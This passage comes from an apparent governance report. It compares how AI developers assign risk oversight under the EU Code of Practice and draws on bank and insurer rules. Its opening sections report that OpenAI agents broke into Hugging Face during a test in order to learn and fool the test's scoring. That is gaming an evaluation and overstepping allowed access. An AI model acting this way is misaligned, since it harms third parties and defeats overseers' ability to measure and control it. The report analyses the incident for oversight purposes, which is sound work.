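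OpenAI's own risk thresholds did not help much either. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts think the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached this level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI uses tests like this one to find out how capable a model is, so if the strictest safeguards apply only after the result, the first test of a Critical model takes place without them. It would be safer to contain each test as though the model might reach the next level.

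OpenAI did better on disclosure. It admitted its role a day after finding the link, published the early warnings it had missed, and let outsiders examine the agents' reasoning.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of that examination in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI. They state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. METR called the access, which included about 1,300 agent transcripts, an excellent precedent.

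The investigators found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce answers.

This investigation was nearly as independent as assurance would be, but it did not cover OpenAI's management. The investigators examined why the agents acted as they did, while OpenAI is reviewing for itself why its staff did not react sooner. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the main management failures, which were the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the repair on 5 July. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes with wider access, including to training data, The Decoder reported. For the Code's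 purposes, access to the staff and records behind the 27 June decision would be just as useful, with the findings going to the Safety and Security Committee.

### How the EU learned of it

OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office as well as the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably matters, because if only the internal prototype had taken part, OpenAI could have argued more easily that the Act's exemption for research before release applied.

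Under the Code, a Signatory has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that its model was involved. If the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July, even though the break-in had started on 11 July and staff had seen related behaviour in May. A company with poor internal escalation can therefore report a breach well after it began and still meet the deadline. The AI Office later made a formal request for information.

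OpenAI's other message to Europe that month was less candid. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, ten days after the public disclosure, describes how OpenAI's practices align with the Code. It uses cybersecurity as its example of governance in practice but does not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI was not hiding the incident, since it was publishing updates elsewhere, but a regulator would have learned more from an account of how the framework had performed that month.

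### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype and paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. These measures took time and computing power.

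The most useful change for governance is that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had been severe enough, they would have had to stop the test because they had found a real problem. The rule also protects junior staff, who no longer have to justify interrupting an expensive test on their own judgement.

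OpenAI is also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), partly because its next model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The new version could name the executive responsible for the risk of losing control of a model during testing, and require that person to tell the Safety and Security Committee when a test continues after a severe alert. In its August plan, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve a restart, but did not say who that would be.

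## What other developers' published policies assign

OpenAI's choice of an Irish board to oversee research in California presents a difficulty that other developers face in a different form. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta develop AI inside much larger businesses, whose directors must also consider advertising, cloud computing or online shopping.

### Whose board oversees the risk

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, Google sells them, and Alphabet, the listed parent, owns both companies. Measure 8.1 refers to the levels of a Signatory's organisation but does not specify whether they include a parent company. Google could name the board of whichever company places Gemini on the EU market. That would fit the wording but have the same weakness as OpenAI's Irish board. Google could instead name Alphabet's board, which has real power over the executives but may never hear about a disputed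 test.

The parent's board is the better choice. If its directors lack time, they can set up a committee and hire experts, but a subsidiary's directors cannot give themselves power over the parent. A committee of the parent's outside directors could reasonably count as the independent body that Measure 8.1 allows. Someone in the research lab would need a duty to report directly to the committee, because bad news otherwise has to pass through several layers of managers.

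Large corporate groups also tend to split responsibility for the risk. People in the lab can postpone a training run, while the heads of other divisions put the model into a search engine or an office program. Each side can assume the other has dealt with the risk.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's policy used to give more detail about who decides. Version 2.0 named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with an "appropriate governance function", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April and has a new section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, fairly calls the section "thin", as it is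 three sentences long and names no council, board or executive. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not publish the allocation.

Once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the unnamed function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before any external release. It can also let the company skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The risk assessment may take into account that another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Trust when it relies heavily on that argument, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require this.

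For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's review of safeguards covers only external releases. Those rules would not require the function to approve a hacking test like OpenAI's, although the company's separate rules on loss of control might cover it.

Google (2026) gave some of the missing names in a report on responsible AI that February. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other forums review the applications that Google builds on the models. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. The council partly addresses the group problem because it includes the parent's directors in the discussion. But they sit on it with the executives they are supposed to oversee, and the council only advises. Alphabet could get much closer to the Code's presumption by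 having those directors meet separately, giving them the test results and letting them delay a launch.

Google's vice president for trust and safety and Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility introduced the company's report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Either might suit the Code's monitoring role if they do not run research or products, but the framework does not mention them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. The Launch Review forum can presumably refuse a release, but its independence depends on who sits on it.

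### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shares its title with OpenAI's but is clearer about who decides. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, who make the final decision on a release. The officers must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

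Microsoft thus leaves the final decision to governance executives rather than to the heads of research and product. The governance executives may have less reason to want a launch, but like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, they could not also serve as independent monitors.

The officers can also pass the decision to "their delegates", and the framework does not limit who these may be. As written, the head of a model team could approve that team's own model. Microsoft already requires that a smaller decision, whether to bring in outside testers, be made only by internal experts independent of the development team. It could apply the same rule to delegates.

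Microsoft's framework gives its Chief Responsible AI Officer one task, reviewing changes to the company's practices before it adopts them. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) identifies the officer as Natasha Crampton, who seems the natural choice for monitor, but the framework doesn't give her that role. Microsoft also has an overarching Responsible AI Council, according to Technology Record (2026), but the framework assigns it no role.

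| Responsibility in Measure 8.1 | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | No body named in the framework; the AGI Futures Council advises | The board, through general corporate procedures |
| Ownership | The Launch Review forum approves releases; no executive named | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Support and monitoring | Nobody named | Possibly the Chief Responsible AI Officer |
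| Assurance | Nobody named | Internal audit, with an unclear scope |

Microsoft does best on assurance, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit. It is less clear whether the auditors test the quality of the risk assessments or only check that the right people signed them. Microsoft also describes a broad remit for board oversight, covering responsible AI, environmental sustainability, privacy, competition law, trade and national security, which leaves limited time for any one model.

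On retaliation, Microsoft promises more than the Code asks for, because it also protects employees who raise concerns only inside the company.

Microsoft's executives have a clear duty to make decisions about all four risks that the Code requires every Signatory to assess, but they have a published standard for only two. Microsoft has set risk thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, it is still researching how to test models and how much risk to accept.

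### Amazon, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Amazon's policy, in the version SaferAI assessed, requires any test result above a critical threshold to go to three people: the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The mix is sensible because the first builds the models and the other two probably do not. But the requirement applies only above the threshold, so a result just below it need not go to anyone outside the development team. SaferAI found no commitment to internal audit and little or nothing on a board risk committee.

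Meta has not signed the Code, but its April 2026 framework names its decision-makers more clearly than Google DeepMind's does. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more tests or safeguards, and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director carries out the risk assessments under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, so the person whose role is closest to monitoring risk reports to the person who approves launches. The institute's reviewers also noted that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions, and recommended that Meta create a way to audit the framework.

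xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, yet its public policy of August 2025 does not specify who decides on a release. The institute's reviewers found no advisory, audit or oversight body in it either. xAI reserves the right to go ahead when the expected benefits outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified, which makes it more important to know who weighs them. The Framework that it must give the AI Office may name someone.

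Mistral, the French developer, signed the whole Code but has published no safety framework, so there is no public record of how it allocates responsibility. This does not prove a breach, because the Code may not have required Mistral to write or publish a framework.

### SaferAI's comparison of twelve policies

The nonprofit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of such policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers took 65 weighted criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored twelve companies on each criterion and supported every score with quotations and reasons. A score of 0% means the policy does not mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately but with important gaps, and 100% means its coverage is exemplary.

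The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest (49%) and Cohere lowest (7%). G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 75%.

| Practice | Best score | Companies at 10% or below |
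|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% (six companies) | 2 |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 90% (G42) | 10 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 9 |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 9 |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% (Anthropic) | 11 |
| Risk culture in daily work | 75% (NVIDIA) | 8 |

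Most companies have written down how they decide on a release, but few say who checks the decision. The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit.

Anthropic got the highest score for a risk officer, 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. That looks generous by the Code's standard, since the researchers could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks them. Cohere got 25% for delegating authority over risk to its chief scientist, which is close to Gannet making its head of research the risk officer. The twelve policies may contain no clear example of a risk officer who meets the Code's stricter test.

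OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored well on board oversight. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, which counts against the argument that part-time directors cannot decide on releases. However, Naver's models are less capable than the leading ones, so its directors have probably faced fewer hard cases.

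The scores for risk culture show how little the companies have written about it. NVIDIA scored highest because it interviews engineers about early signs of risk and runs regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory information security training, a small part of what Measure 8.3 covers. xAI also scored 50%, for a policy under which it may survey employees about future developments in AI. The Code's indicator is instead a survey on whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

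The gap between the median and the best available practice was 55 percentage points for governance, the widest of the four areas studied. For risk analysis it was 22 points, because no company scored well. The researchers suggest that companies have not adopted mature governance practices they could borrow from other industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That seems right, since a company can appoint an auditor without waiting for new research.

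However, the 75% figure probably overstates what a leading developer would find easy to promise. Companies outside the leading group had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a strict promise is easier to make if a company's models are nowhere near dangerous. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which got the top marks for a management risk committee and for outside audits.

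### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored companies' written policies, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its policy. Anthropic got 25% for board oversight because its policy did not mention a risk committee, but its board had one by October 2026. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. SaferAI also gave credit for a commitment to hire an auditor without assessing whether the auditor was competent or independent.

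The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria and two others reviewed the assessment, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little. The gap between Anthropic's 49% and Google DeepMind's 12% is too large for such disagreement to explain, though the scores measure only what the companies had published.

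The study also predates the current policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. For Anthropic, it assessed the May 2025 version. Google DeepMind's new governance section would add little to the company's score because it names nobody. Meta's revision would probably raise its score more, since it gives two executives specific tasks.

### Whether governance improved in 2026

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its 2026 edition allow a rough comparison over time. An outside panel graded the companies on evidence up to November 2025, and again on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

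| Company | Governance and accountability, winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, two improved, one stayed level and five fell. The lower grades don't establish that governance got worse at those five companies. Two of the eight panel members left between the editions and one joined, each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and some of the lower grades reflect companies' silence more than known failures. The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a company such as DeepSeek, which has no published policy and no reported retaliation.

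These grades also cover rather different matters from Measure 8.1. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. On whistleblowing, the Future of Life Institute found that written policies had improved but conduct often did not match them. Its reviewers were most critical of Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

Risk officers, audits and board committees count toward a separate grade for safety frameworks, as part of one of its four indicators. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D+ to D. OpenAI's stayed at C+. These grades are only partly independent of SaferAI's results, because the institute's own panel assigned them using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The reviewers still found binding authority and independent oversight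 weak across the published frameworks.

A third source is the voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations describe their own practices, including how they govern AI and manage incidents. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports between June and September 2026, up from 25 published in 2025. The scheme does not score the reports, and the OECD changed the questionnaire in 2026 to simplify it and attract smaller companies. A higher share of organisations ticking a box for governance could therefore reflect a different question or a different mix of respondents. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

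## How EU law makes control functions independent in banks and insurers

SaferAI suggests that AI developers could borrow mature governance practices from other industries, and finance is the easiest place to test this. Since 2014, EU law has barred a bank's chief executive from acting alone to dismiss the head of risk, and Measure 8.1 has no such rule. The EU introduced the rule because of the 2008 financial crisis. Control functions such as risk management often lacked resources, status or expertise at the time, according to the *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidelines for banks and their supervisors. The EBA does not think weak governance directly triggered the crisis, but it thinks banks with sound governance got through it much better.

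### What protects a bank's head of risk

The main law is the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, which the EU amended in 2024. Member states must carry out a directive through their own laws, and they had until 10 January 2026 to do so for most of the amendments (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/1619*, 2024).

The directive groups risk management, compliance and internal audit together as internal control functions. The text published by the Council of the EU requires each to have "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body". A significant bank must also have a risk committee of non-executive directors. The committee decides what risk information it receives, in what format and how often, so managers cannot limit it to infrequent, favourable summaries.

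A bank's head of risk can report directly to the supervising directors and warn them about a particular danger. The bank cannot remove the head of risk without those directors' prior approval, and the 2024 amendment extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The pay of staff in control functions depends on whether they meet their own objectives, regardless of the results of the business they check. The board's remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of the heads of these functions.

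If Gannet were a bank, its risk officer could take the dispute over the new model's safeguards to the risk committee without asking the chief executive. The officer's bonus could not depend on the launch. If the chief executive wanted to replace the officer with someone more accommodating, the outside directors would have to agree first, and they would presumably ask why this had come up nine days before a release. The law guarantees the officer a hearing before people who can overrule the chief executive, but they could still approve the replacement or side with the head of product on the safeguards.

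A chief executive can also get around the rule without removing anybody, for example by leaving the risk officer out of meetings or keeping vacancies in the department unfilled. The directive's requirement for authority and resources covers these tactics in principle, but they are much harder to prove than a dismissal.

The EBA's 2021 guidelines require banks to let the head of risk challenge management's decisions, and to record the grounds for any objection. A bank may also give the head of risk a veto over decisions made below board level, provided it defines what the veto covers and how managers can appeal. Bank regulators made this veto, which Measure 8.1 leaves out, optional, but they were much firmer about the head of risk's dismissal and access to the board.

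The guidelines also set out a procedure for new products, the closest thing in banking to the release of a new model. The risk function assesses the product beforehand, and the bank should not sell it until the bank has the resources to understand and manage the risks. Applied to Gannet, this would prevent a launch while the testers were still waiting for chips.

A bank too small or simple to justify a separate head of risk can give the job to another senior person alongside their other work, but only if that person has no conflict of interest and enough time. This rule is better for small companies than the Code's. It would let Tern give the monitoring to its finance chief and clearly rule out its head of research, which the Code leaves uncertain. Internal audit must stay separate from every other function, even in a small bank.

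The EBA's draft also covers banks run from outside the EU. Their EU branches and subsidiaries "cannot be empty shells" and need enough substance of their own to get a licence. A bank supervisor would therefore ask what OpenAI's Irish board can actually do before accepting it as an overseer. The AI Act does not license providers, so the AI Office has no equivalent opportunity to ask.

### Suitability checks and written duties

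Banks must also check that key function holders who are not on the management body have a good reputation, integrity and enough knowledge and experience. The directive had no framework for vetting them before the 2024 amendment, as Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) explains. At large banks, supervisors also assess the heads of the control functions and the chief financial officer, and can block or remove anyone unsuitable. Some countries do this before the person starts and others afterwards. A large bank must apply at least 30 working days before a top executive or the chair takes up the post.

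The AI Office would find it hard to judge candidates' competence as bank supervisors do. A bank supervisor can compare a candidate with thousands of people who have managed credit risk through several recessions, whereas almost nobody has more than a few years' experience managing the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Conflicts of interest are much easier to check, because an official with no technical training could notice that a person proposed to monitor risk also runs research.

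Banks must also keep a written statement of duties for each executive director, senior manager and key function holder, along with a map of who reports to whom. Supervisors can ask for these at any time. The EBA (2025) sought to specify the requirement further in its draft guidelines, and some respondents objected. *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* called the level of detail excessive, warned of legal uncertainty and unnecessary costs, and argued for protecting the principle of collective board responsibility. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2025) wanted the guidelines to acknowledge that differences between national governance systems reflect deliberate choices.

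The point about collective responsibility carries some weight for decisions that a board takes together, such as approving a strategy, but much less for tasks that an executive manages alone. The directive also expressly preserves the board's overall responsibility. The burden is small compared with the harm that confusion can cause in an emergency. OpenAI did not promise to clarify who could stop or restart a test until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A bank would have had to map its lines of responsibility in advance.

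National law must allow fines for breaches, up to 10% of annual turnover for a bank and €5 million for a person. If the breach continues, supervisors can add up to €50,000 a day for a person for up to six months, which comes to about €9 million. They can also temporarily ban the person from working in banks and withdraw a bank's licence.

### Insurers and the fourth key function

Insurers follow the Solvency II directive of 2009, which has applied since 2016. It requires four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and an actuarial function. The people who run an insurer or hold a key function must be "fit" (have suitable qualifications, knowledge and experience) and "proper" (have integrity and a good reputation). The insurer tells its supervisor who they are and provides the information needed to assess whether they meet this standard.

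The EU's detailed rules of 2015 require insurers to keep these functions free from influences that could compromise their objectivity. The functions must report any major problem in their area directly to the board. But Solvency II does not require the directors to approve the removal of an insurer's head of risk, who is therefore less protected on this point than a bank's.

The actuarial function deserves more attention from AI developers than it gets. Actuaries coordinate the estimate of how much money the insurer needs to pay future claims, judge whether the data are good enough, and report to the board in writing at least once a year, including on any deficiencies. The people responsible for this difficult estimate are therefore separate from both the managers who want to sell policies and the general risk function. At Gannet, the risk officer's department both estimates how dangerous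 a model is and monitors how the company uses it. A separate evaluation function that reported to the directors every year would give them a second account of what the tests can and cannot show. Tern could not afford one, but a company with 2,000 staff probably could.

### The financial rules beside Measure 8.1

| | EU banks | EU insurers | Measure 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Heads of control functions can go directly to the supervising directors | Key functions report major problems directly to the board | Assurance goes to the directors or another independent body; no set route for the risk officer |
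| Removal | Needs the supervising directors' prior approval | No approval needed under EU law; the supervisor must learn of changes | No rule |
| Pay | Independent of the business they check; a board committee oversees pay for the heads | Bonuses independent of the business they check | No rule, though Measure 8.3 lists incentives as an indicator |
| Combination of roles | Audit always separate; risk and compliance can be combined with other work in simpler banks if there is no conflict | Possible on conditions, with tighter ones for audit | In larger companies that want the presumption, the monitor cannot run research or product; no rule for the auditor |
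| Supervisor's approval | Supervisors of large banks assess the heads and can block or remove them | Supervisors receive information on fitness | None |
| Personal liability | Fines of up to €5 million, and temporary bans | Mostly a matter for national law | None |
| Sanctions on the company | Up to 10% of turnover; loss of licence | Mostly a matter for national law; loss of licence | None under the Code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |

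A developer could adopt the banks' position in the first four rows now by changing its own rules. Anthropic, for instance, could require its board to approve any change of Responsible Scaling Officer. The last three rows depend on a supervisor with powers over individuals and licences, and the AI Act gives the AI Office neither power.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The United Kingdom goes further than the EU in making individuals answer for what happens in their part of a company. It does so in large part because of the collapse of HBOS, a large bank that taxpayers and Lloyds rescued in 2008.

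Paul Moore, HBOS's former head of group regulatory risk, told members of Parliament in 2009 that he had lost his job in 2004 after warning that the bank was growing too fast. He said his successor came from sales and had never been a risk manager. HBOS denied dismissing him for his warnings. An inquiry rejected his claims, but HBOS had commissioned it from KPMG, its own auditor. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *An accident waiting to happen* that HBOS's risk function had low status beside the divisions that made the money. It found that successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk and knew that their careers depended on moving elsewhere in the bank. No rule about dismissal would have solved this career problem, because an officer who hopes to run a division has a reason to stay friendly with the people who already do.

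The regulator fined only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending. Responsibility at the top of large banks was so widely shared that it was hard to pin a failure on anyone. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms, was the response. It has three main parts:

- A regulator must approve each senior manager in advance, including a bank's chief risk officer and head of internal audit.
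- Each of them has a written statement of responsibilities, so that the regulator can tell afterwards whose area a failure was in.
- If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that area who did not take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove this.

A separate criminal offence covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, with up to seven years in prison.

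The best comparison for an AI company is the case of Carlos Abarca, who was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly. The regulator examined whether he had checked enough before relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. It did not have to show that he intended the failure or even knew about it.

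A regulator with the same power over OpenAI could have asked who was responsible for hacking tests in July 2026, and whether that person took reasonable steps to monitor them.

A UK rule would suit the Code even better. It requires banks to make a non-executive director responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. If Gannet's chief executive sidelined the risk officer, that director would have to explain why they let it happen. The rule also helps against subtle pressure that a rule on removing the risk officer doesn't cover.

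It is less clear that the regime has made banks safer. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their regulator and there was no comparison group. Fines against senior managers have been rare. Supporters reply that the statements of responsibilities change behaviour without fines, because people take more care over work when they are named as responsible for it. That is plausible, but fines could also be rare if the regime had no effect.

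Personal liability could also make companies less open. OpenAI published the warnings it had missed within weeks of the break-in. If one executive had faced a fine for each missed warning, that executive's lawyers would probably have wanted a shorter report. The UK test reduces this problem a little, because an executive can admit a mistake without admitting a failure to take reasonable steps. For AI developers, the written statement of responsibilities is the part most clearly worth copying. Personal fines make more sense for concealment or ignoring a known danger than for misjudging a new one.

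### The Financial Stability Board's culture indicators

HBOS had a risk function, but its staff gave it little weight. Bank supervisors therefore also look at culture. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board published its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture*, which lists four indicators, each with more detailed signs. The Code's seven indicators overlap heavily with them.

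| Board's indicator | What supervisors look for | Closest in Measure 8.3 | What the Code leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Leaders follow the values they announce and learn from past failures | Leaders set the tone and communicate the Framework | Learning from past failures |
| Accountability | Staff know which risks they own, pass problems up, and face consequences for taking too much risk | Reporting channels, knowledge of the whistleblower policy, no retaliation | Consequences for taking too much risk |
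| Communication and challenge | Managers welcome dissent, and control functions have the same stature as the business | People can challenge decisions on systemic risk | The stature of control functions |
| Incentives | Pay, promotion and succession planning reward sound handling of risk | Incentives and independence for staff who assess and mitigate risk | Promotion and succession |

The Code is more specific than EU financial rules about speaking up, but weaker on the consequences for people who take too much risk. A head of product who launched two models before the risk review was finished could score well on every indicator in Measure 8.3 if staff felt free to complain about the early launches. A bank supervisor would also ask whether those launches had affected the head of product's bonus.

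Promotion matters at Gannet for the same reason it did at HBOS. If every former risk officer at Gannet has moved to a worse job, the current one has reason to expect the same.

The Financial Stability Board told supervisors to consider the indicators of risk culture together and not to treat them as a checklist. Even so, Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* reports that supervisors have no agreed definition of culture, which makes it hard to discuss and even harder to assess. Some want to look only at attitudes to risk and compliance, while others want to look at the whole organisation. Starling sells tools for measuring culture, so it has an interest in the problem, but the complaint is common.

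*3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), published by FMSB, an industry standards body for financial markets, concludes that poor culture undermines even well-designed risk frameworks. It also urges care with "split" lines, in which a team sits partly in the business and partly in the function that checks it, because they can dilute responsibility. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds a similarly split position.

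### Whether independent risk managers reduce risk

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They studied about 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States and built an index of the strength and independence of each one's risk management from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
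- whether the officer was an executive;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than those of other banks.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower "tail risk" during it. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profitability in the next.

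Cautious bankers may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so the officers may not be the cause of the safety. Using the previous year's score helps with timing, but neither that nor controlling for differences that researchers can observe removes this problem. The bias could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it.

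The index also measures the risk officer's status better than the officer's independence, since none of its six facts is about who can dismiss the officer. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, comes closer to measuring independence. US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or went with worse performance. Banks with careful boards may choose this reporting line, so the study does not settle causation either, but it supports giving the officer direct access to the board.

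Two later studies give reason to doubt that creating the post or the committee is enough. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, followed 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010. After banks appointed a chief risk officer, they tended to hold more of the new and risky derivatives that did so much damage in 2008. The researchers suggest that risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and these products looked good on that measure. They also suggest that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

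In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), René Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a board risk committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. They argue that a reduction was never likely, because the committee's job is to help the bank take the amount of risk it has chosen, and a bank with an excellent committee can still choose to take more.

These results are largely compatible, because the studies that found a benefit compared officers with more or less status, or with different reporting lines, while the more sceptical ones looked at the effect of having an officer or a committee at all. The evidence therefore supports the parts of the bank rules that Measure 8.1 leaves out, such as the direct line to the board, more strongly than it supports the measure's list of roles. The finding about traders also supports the Code's rule that the heads of research and product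 should keep ownership of the risk when a company appoints someone to monitor it.

Stulz's argument is a more serious problem for AI developers than for banks. A bank's shareholders lose money if it takes too much risk, so they have some reason to limit that risk. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the developer's shareholders, and an independent committee that applied a reckless developer's chosen level of risk would not protect those people.

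### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, failed on 10 March 2023. Its chief risk officer had stepped down in April 2022, and the bank did not appoint a successor until the end of December. US rules required a bank of its size to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

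Before it failed, the bank had invested a large inflow of deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. As rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and by the end of the year the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against roughly $16 billion of equity. When it announced a loss on selling other bonds the following March, depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day.

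The bank bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer, so the eight months without one probably mattered more for what it did next. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had been breaching its own limits on interest rate risk. In April 2022 the bank responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds. In the first half of that year it also got rid of most of its hedges against rising rates. A strong risk officer would have had good reason to object to both decisions, but the bank might not have listened.

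The bank's organisation chart would not have shown any neglect of risk either. Its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, which would have counted in its favour on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, and Barr's review criticised them for not acting forcefully enough on those findings.

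The change of assumption is the most instructive part for an AI developer. If Gannet's model fails a safety threshold, the company can improve the safeguards or decide that the test measured the wrong thing. The second response is sometimes right, because tests of AI models are often poor. But someone who does not benefit from the launch should have to approve that decision, and the company should record the old result next to the new one. A long vacancy in the risk post is also a warning sign that outsiders can check. The AI Office could ask Signatories to report a vacancy within a few days.

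### Whether bank rules suit AI developers

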